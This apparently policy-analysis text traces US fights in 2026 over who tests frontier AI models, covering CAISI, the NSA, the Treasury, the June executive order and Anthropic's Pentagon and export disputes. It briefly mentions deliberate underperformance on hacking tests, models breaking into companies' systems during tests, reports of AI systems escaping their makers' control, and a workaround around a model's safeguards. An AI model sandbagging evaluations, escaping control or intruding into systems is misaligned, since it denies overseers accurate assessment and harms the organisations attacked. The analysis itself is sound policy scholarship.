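In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos could do this in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave about 40 organisations access to look for weaknesses in their own software. Uren reports that Mozilla fixed around 270 bugs in its Firefox browser with help from Mythos and other models, and that Mozilla stressed that the software it had built around the models was also extremely important.

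On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks were preparing for Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that the banks also warned Bessent and the Treasury that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of those systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026. Private alternatives could not have handled all of that volume if Fedwire had failed.

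This explains much of the Treasury's later role. The Treasury was responsible for the financial system and moved its own money the same way the banks did, though it was not an obvious choice to test AI models. The banks described a danger and apparently did not ask for any particular agency to test models, so the term "venue shopping" does not fit them well. Bessent responded by seeking a bigger part in AI policy. That was partly a bid for more authority, but a Treasury secretary who ignored such a warning would have been negligent.

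Mythos also strengthened the NSA's claim. In 2025 the administration had mostly treated frontier models as products that American companies had to sell before Chinese ones did. A model that can hack into a bank is still a product, but it also interests intelligence agencies that do their own hacking. The NSA was testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Senior NSA officials also argued that the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder to repair without it. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". OpenAI soon offered a model with similar abilities to a select group, so the administration could not treat the problem as specific to Anthropic.

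### CAISI's four-day director

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns lost the job within days to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts of the change differ. In Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department said it decided not to proceed with Burns's appointment while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. Goldman (2026), *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove Burns, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

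The likeliest explanation consistent with these accounts seems to be that the White House objected and Commerce then found someone else. In that case, Commerce had lost control over who ran its testing unit before any plan to move the testing became public. No public evidence connects the two events, but CAISI's new director had been in the job for less than two weeks when the argument over its future began.

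### The May agreements and the ODNI proposal

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, was also an argument for keeping the work in Commerce. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part. The announcement also repeated that CAISI was the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

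The day before the announcement, news reports had said that the White House was considering a system for vetting new models. By Thursday the administration was backing away from tighter regulation, and on Friday, 8 May, a lobbyist told *Politico* that different factions wanted different things. CAISI took the announcement off its website the same day. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that CAISI had instructions to remove it while the White House worked out its executive order. The agreements apparently survived, since analysts still counted them as current in June, but Commerce lost its public claim to be the industry's first contact.

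Three days later, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the *Washington Post* (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that the administration was "sharply split" over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role. The office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had proposed a large centre in ODNI to evaluate new models, and Commerce officials were resisting.

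### The case for each side

The intelligence agencies said their experience assessing threats made them better judges of a model's risks to national security, according to Crypto Briefing's *Trump administration divided over expanding US spy agencies’ AI role*. They know which attacks foreign governments have tried and which defences have failed, and much of that is secret. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" not to give the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, but also wanted Commerce to have a role.

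That is a reason for intelligence officers to take part in testing but not to run it, because CAISI's agreements already let experts from other agencies join. Some officials in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere also wanted testing to be mandatory, according to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a summary of the *Post*'s reporting. Moving testing to ODNI would not by itself have made it mandatory, because neither ODNI nor CAISI could compel developers to submit models.

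According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce officials predicted that companies would become less willing to hand over their models voluntarily if the testers worked for spy agencies, and that other countries would come to see American safety testing as a weapon.

The evidence only partly supports the prediction about companies. Much of the industry preferred CAISI as its contact for testing, according to a later report on the dispute carried by the local broadcaster KQ2. But the NSA was already using Mythos while the officials argued, and Anthropic publicly welcomed the June order that gave the NSA a leading role.

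The argument about foreign governments was stronger. Google had told the White House in 2025 that it wanted other countries to accept tests done in a developer's home country. A regulator in Brazil or Germany cannot check a classified result and has little reason to trust one from an agency that may be spying on the regulator's government.

Commerce officials also said CAISI had the better testers. Later evidence is mixed. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so the comparison supports enlarging CAISI at least as much as replacing it.

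The NSA had a conflict of interest that neither side seems to have discussed much in public. An agency that uses a new model to find a software flaw can tell the software's maker, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The day after Trump cancelled the signing, Görgen, a Brazilian government adviser, argued in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026) that a model the NSA sees first has become part of one country's intelligence apparatus rather than passed a safety review. That is too sweeping, because the NSA also defends American systems and the same test can serve both purposes. But the conflict is still a good reason to want a second tester that has no interest in exploiting the flaws.

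### The cancelled signing

Late on 19 May the White House gave companies a draft order, which Trump was due to sign at a ceremony on Thursday 21 May. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning Trump spoke with Elon Musk, with Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and with David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

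Sacks opposed the review, whichever agency ran it. He reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. He had also said on television that Chinese and other foreign models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and that the government should therefore strengthen American computer systems rather than restrict American companies.

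His last argument was a weaker reason to reject this draft than it sounds, because the draft was partly meant to give hospitals, banks and utilities early use of the best models for defence. The fear of compulsion was more reasonable. The draft ruled out licensing under its own terms, but within weeks the administration used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

There may also have been a pettier reason. *Politico* reported that several leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony and planned to send deputies, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

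The industry was divided. Some companies thought 90 days of government access before release was far too long, and one industry source, speaking to Axios, questioned the Treasury's expertise in software vulnerabilities, an area that CISA and NIST normally led. OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Republicans were also divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

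Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then worked with Bessent and Cairncross to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that their models would only get more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. The officials met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

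### Who does what under section 3

Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, calls for a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to them. Both are due within 60 days. The section separately addresses who decides that a model is a "covered frontier model".

| Body | Designing the benchmark and framework | Deciding what is a "covered frontier model" |
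|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead | Its director decides |
| Treasury | Joint lead | Not named |
| CISA | Joint lead | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, on behalf of the chief of staff | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | Not named |
| ODNI | Not named | Not named |
| CAISI | Not named | Not named |

Commerce could therefore comment on the design of the test but had no guaranteed say in which models the government would cover. CAISI could still contribute through NIST, its parent agency, or as one of the "other agencies" that the order allows to help, but neither route guaranteed it a role. ODNI's formal role was no stronger, so Cairncross did not get the centre his office had proposed, and the most important decision went to the NSA.

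A developer that joins can ask whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The wording sets this period before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer, though several news reports described it as 30 days before public release. The section has no provision for cases where the government finds something alarming, but it rules out any new licensing requirement, so the developer could apparently still release the model.

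Participation may be less optional in practice. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models. They also thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight, which Sacks feared and some safety advocates hoped for.

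*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collected the views of researchers at a think tank that broadly welcomed the order. One noticed that outside evaluators had no apparent role. Another worried that a system built around release dates could easily miss powerful models that a company uses internally and never plans to release.

### What changed between the drafts

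Accounts of the May draft conflict on whether CAISI had a part in it. The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and imposed reporting requirements on developers. A Lawfare analysis described the order as extending CAISI's existing arrangement, mostly by adding coordination.

The leaked text settles most of this. The version that Gizmodo printed in full does not name CAISI or require developers to report anything, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role. The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order and found two notable differences, neither of them about CAISI (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). An earlier draft may have been more favorable to CAISI, but The Next Web was describing the text that Axios had obtained, and Axios (2026) published that text as the order stood when Trump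 cancelled it. Lawfare's account is defensible as a description of practice, because companies were already showing models to CAISI before release, but it is a poor guide to who would have been in charge under the draft.

The first difference BGR found was the cut from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The second was that the draft called for consulting NIST's director, while the signed order called for consulting the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. That gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal role in the process but did not give his department any new power.

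Sacks got less out of the delay than some reports suggested. The voluntary framework and the ban on licensing were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, though Sacks may have won them in earlier negotiations. A source told Axios that he had secured the framework and had pushed for the ban with Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*).

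Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he also said White House officials had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". That limit is not in the order, so it would last only as long as the people applying the order accepted it. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost the broader dispute.

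### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

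The *Journal* linked the instruction to fears that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy makes sense for some results, since thieves could use a report explaining exactly how a model broke into a bank, but it makes much less sense when applied to everything CAISI published. On 1 May, for instance, the unit had released an evaluation of a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its earlier reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

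Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, relied on that example when he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". His letter of 26 June praised the NSA's expertise and argued that the two bodies should work together. Budd's office sent copies to Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and the NSA's director, among others, so he evidently was not sure who could reverse the decision. He was appealing to the officials who had issued the instruction, and a letter from one senator could not overrule them.

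In May, Cairncross wanted to move testing out of Commerce but did not succeed. In June he helped make Commerce's testing resemble an intelligence agency's, with results that only insiders could read. People who had preferred Commerce because its work was public therefore lost much of the benefit, even though the testers stayed there. The forum that European interior ministers had chosen also changed after 1999, but that required a series of treaties, while CAISI changed on an instruction from the White House.

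Fall left in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of CAISI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

### How well the theory explains it

The first part of this story fits Baumgartner and Jones's account. As AI came to be seen as a cyber weapon, officials who had paid less attention to it as a product became involved and then gained authority over it. Eight weeks passed between the Treasury's meeting with the banks and the signing of the order, whereas the nuclear monopoly took about a decade to break down.

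But the change was smaller than it looks from the dates. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already given the NSA classified tests for hacking. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed the NSA's role, called the order a "rehash" of Biden's 2023 order and several bills. In 2025 many advocates had also chosen to describe safety as a national security issue, which made it easier to argue for putting security agencies in charge. Mythos gave officials an urgent reason to act on an argument they had already heard. What was new was that the NSA's director would decide which models to cover, the Treasury would share the lead, and CAISI would have no named part.

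The danger was hacking, so expertise is enough to explain the NSA's role but not the Treasury's, which owed more to the banks' warning and to Bessent's standing with Trump and with business. The CSIS analysis also questioned whether the order would change much for developers, since most were already giving models to CAISI before release. An order led by Commerce would probably have been voluntary too, though it might have covered biological weapons and allowed more publication.

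The theory fits the people involved less well. In Schattschneider's account, the losing side in a conflict tries to bring in a bigger audience. Sacks had been losing the argument among officials and instead took it to one person, Trump. Görgen observes that neither Sacks nor the two chief executives who spoke to Trump held office in the negotiations they helped to overturn.

Pralle and Guiraudon allow for officials who shop for venues, but the officials in Guiraudon's study moved to a forum that excluded their domestic opponents. An appeal to the president is different because he oversees all the agencies in the dispute. He can change what an order says without moving the work to different agencies. That is roughly what happened here, as the same three agencies led the work before and after Sacks intervened.

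The winning officials also became divided. By mid-June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross had looked like a venue shopper when he proposed putting the centre in ODNI, but his complaint about the Treasury looks more like an attempt to protect his own authority.

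Officials' personal standing could also change faster than any agency's mission. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour for straying from the administration's message in interviews. Ten days after the signing, he imposed the export restriction on Anthropic, and a senior official soon praised him for "fixing a problem". Commerce suddenly regained power through its export controls rather than its testers. None of these arrangements rested on a new law, so the White House could change them again at any time.

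## How Anthropic contested a Pentagon designation and an export restriction, 2026

Baumgartner and Jones expected people who lose in one venue to look for a more sympathetic one. Anthropic lost to the administration twice in the first half of 2026. It fought the Pentagon's designation in court and in public, but when the Commerce Department restricted its newest models, the company appealed to officials in Washington.

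### A contract dispute becomes a security designation

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, seemed content with those terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it thought existing law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities.

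On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*, so Hegseth had other suppliers.

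### Two laws and two courts

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might make sensitive computer systems unsafe. The government usually applies it to companies linked to foreign opponents such as China. Hegseth relied on two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and applies to "any person".

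The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that the two laws also send challenges to different courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the 2018 act. Anthropic could take the rest of the dispute to an ordinary trial court, and it chose the one in San Francisco, its home city. It sued in both courts on 9 March. Suing was policy venue shopping, although Congress had already determined which court would hear half of the case.

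On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders while the case continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion under the 2018 act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the case quickly.

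### Why the judges disagreed

Lin made her final ruling on 27 August. For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Lin found most of her evidence in the government's own documents. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also backed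 away from its claim that Anthropic could disable a deployed model, and nobody now disputed that this was impossible.

The judge concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. She also ruled that they should have let the company respond first, and that the 2010 law did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude.

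On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The act covers manipulating a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains its restrictions into each new version of Claude, and the majority thought this could count as manipulation even if the company's intentions were good. Anthropic could not switch off a model it had already delivered, but the majority thought this did not resolve the problem, because the Pentagon would need newer models.

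| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which supply chain law applied? | The 2010 law | The 2018 act |
| What counts as a risk? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes | No; Anthropic got a hearing later and lost |
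| What was the result? | The designation under the 2010 law and the wider bans fell | The exclusion from Pentagon systems stood |

The difference between the laws explains part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted, which the difference in wording cannot explain.

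The Pentagon's worry about reliability had some basis. After an American operation in January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to the use. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the example Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

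Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, defended the government's position on principle. He said in a statement from the institute that a company may decline the military's business but cannot become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker reason to call the company a security risk, especially as Lin found that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

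Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She thought "manipulation" in the 2018 act meant deliberate deception, because the act lists it alongside words such as "sabotage", and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between obeying the secretary and being treated as a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

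On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By late November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the wider bans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's ruling too.

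### The public and Congress

Schattschneider expected the losing side in a conflict to appeal to a wider audience, and Anthropic did so before it had formally lost. Amodei published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed them with the *New York Times* in February. In his memo, Michael objected to this kind of publicity, accusing Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. The publicity probably made the Pentagon's response harsher, but it also gave Anthropic its best legal argument in San Francisco, that officials were punishing its speech. A company that had refused the contract quietly would have found this much harder to show.

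Once the dispute reached court, outsiders could join it by filing briefs. Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The government had one supporting brief, from Thayer. Anthropic's coalition would be impressive in a congressional hearing, but it did not persuade two of the three judges.

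Congress played a much smaller part. Hegseth notified congressional committees, as the 2010 law required, but his letters did not describe any less drastic measures he had considered. Congress could narrow the definition of a supply chain risk in either law, which would help every contractor. But changing the law would take far longer than an emergency request to a judge, and Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the bans took full effect.

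### How an export rule stopped a release

The second dispute began on Friday 12 June with the BIS directive against foreign nationals' use of Mythos 5 and of Fable 5, the version available to the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter.

An export rule can control a release even when nothing crosses a border, because American law can also treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Officials normally apply this principle to cases such as a foreign engineer reading the designs for a jet engine, where the employer knows who is reading them. A chatbot has a vast number of users, and its developer usually does not know their nationalities, so Anthropic had to shut out Americans too.

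The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could have kept its American customers, but it would still have had to lock out its own foreign staff, who may be best able to fix a flaw in the model.

A warning from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, apparently prompted the directive. Axios reported that Amazon had taken safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the worry was that foreign adversaries could get around the limits on the models' ability to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the workaround succeeded only in narrow circumstances and had revealed minor, already known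 flaws. It added that other public models could do the same, according to a summary of its statement in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, the damage may come before a careful review ends. The voluntary testing system that Trump had just ordered did not exist yet, while export law was available that Friday evening. But if Anthropic was right about other public models, switching off two models would have protected very little. The dispute with the Pentagon also made people wonder whether the administration was punishing Anthropic again, which the administration's allies denied.

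### The appeal to Bessent and Wiles

Anthropic went to Washington to try to get the directive reversed, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export-control order forces Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5*. A lawsuit would have been less promising than the one against the Pentagon because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the general statute that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions, although companies can still make constitutional claims. Anthropic also had customers who could not use its best products, so it needed an answer within days.

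Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Bessent had heard Amazon's complaint, but he also knew from the banks that such a model could help them find weaknesses before criminals did. Wiles had already helped restore contact between the White House and Anthropic. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for different demands, closer to the views of the former AI adviser David Sacks. Transformer calls these demands friendlier to industry but does not list them, so it is unclear which, if any, Anthropic accepted.

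CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Even so, Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Fall's meetings may have helped officials agree on a solution, but nobody had to follow his advice. The decision depended mostly on who could persuade Lutnick, or persuade the president to overrule him.

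The administration partly relaxed the restriction later in June and lifted it on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Commerce kept its authority over exports, and no court had decided whether BIS could lawfully use that authority to control an online model. BIS could still send another developer the same kind of letter.

In a less dramatic case, Transformer reports that the administration held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, again with CAISI only peripherally involved, but gives no dates or reasons. Trump's June order, however, created no power to approve a model. An informal delay is difficult to fight in court. Anthropic could show Lin a signed designation and two social media posts, but a company that postpones a launch after talking with officials may have nothing for a judge to strike down.

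### Speed, rules and access

In her first order, Judge Lin granted Anthropic temporary relief 17 days after it sued, about as quickly as the Commerce Department granted it permanent relief. A final answer from the courts takes much longer, and nearly nine months after the lawsuits began, Anthropic had won one case, lost the other and could expect more appeals in both.

A court ruling can also protect other companies by limiting what future officials may do. But a company that sues and loses may leave everyone worse off. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, said the ruling widened the range of conduct that could make a contractor a supply chain risk. Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to limit the Pentagon's power, but the majority confirmed a broad version of it. The June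 appeal did not put other developers at risk in this way, but it did not protect them either.

Both disputes support the claim that those who lose in one venue look for another, but they also show that another venue has to be available. In February Trump announced the ban himself, so there was no more senior official to persuade. In June the letter came from Lutnick, and Bessent and Wiles could press his department to reconsider.

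The two routes could also help each other. On 17 April, while Anthropic was suing the government, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. The talks did not end the designation, but Lin cited the government's interest in working with Anthropic on Mythos as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

To sue the government, a company needs money for lawyers, a formal decision to challenge, and the ability to survive the government's displeasure while the case continues. Anthropic had plenty of other customers, but a contractor that earns most of its income from the Pentagon might accept almost any terms rather than sue. Trade associations offer such companies some protection because they can file a brief without any one member taking the lead.

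Amazon could take its complaint to the Treasury secretary, which very few companies can do. Although the White House was hostile to Anthropic, the company got a hearing because banks and intelligence agencies wanted to use Mythos. The Brennan Center points out that some AI developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while they lobbied the administration. If a start-up without powerful customers had had the same flaw in its model, the model would probably have stayed offline for longer than 18 days.

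## The White House takes charge of model testing, July to December 2026

The June order's first deadlines, on 2 July, were for protecting the government's military and national security networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The hacking test and the voluntary framework for early access to models were due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the work was done, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The week before, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had already reported the attack on Hugging Face.

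### The unpublished framework

Hardly anyone outside the government and a few companies could judge the result. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that both the test and the threshold a model must reach to count as covered are classified. The framework is not classified, but the White House did not release it or say when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

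OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and Sam Altman had visited the White House to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. Consulting the companies made sense because a voluntary system depends on their participation, but outsiders cannot tell what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the test than for the framework. A developer could train a model to do well on a published hacking test, or to do badly on purpose. That worry does not apply to the framework's ordinary terms, such as who may hold a copy of an unreleased model or what officials do after an alarming result.

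Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Liu wanted assessments from research centres that work under contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with federal officials still making the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

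Liu also pointed out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive a model before its general release. A bank left out might have to wait for a tool its competitors are already using to find flaws in their software. Liu wanted NIST to publish the criteria, which would have returned a small part of the decision to the Commerce Department.

The order had not named CAISI, but the unit kept some of the work. Transformer wrote during the summer that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, and Reuters reported in October that it had a role in the framework. Neither explained what it would do. CAISI was most likely included because it already employed experienced testers and knew the developers.

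### A new name for AI and a pact with the companies

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Technology executives who had attended a White House summit signed a separate accord, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

The accord is voluntary. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November. By then the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. The accord therefore left most safety decisions with the companies. They would probably have chosen this venue themselves, although there is no public evidence of who proposed it.

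The order changed the government's vocabulary, but its most important provision may be the one requiring a legal definition of "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft it. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Later rules that used the word in that sense might not cover most of the models that companies now sell. If the definition simply means AI, the order changes only the terminology.

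A new name can also change a policy image. Trump evidently likes "super intelligence" because it sounds impressive, but people who fear losing control of AI had used the same word for that danger for years. Trump came close to acknowledging this on 4 December, when he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Giella also found that some agencies were still calling it AI more than two months after the order.

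### The Super Intelligence Force

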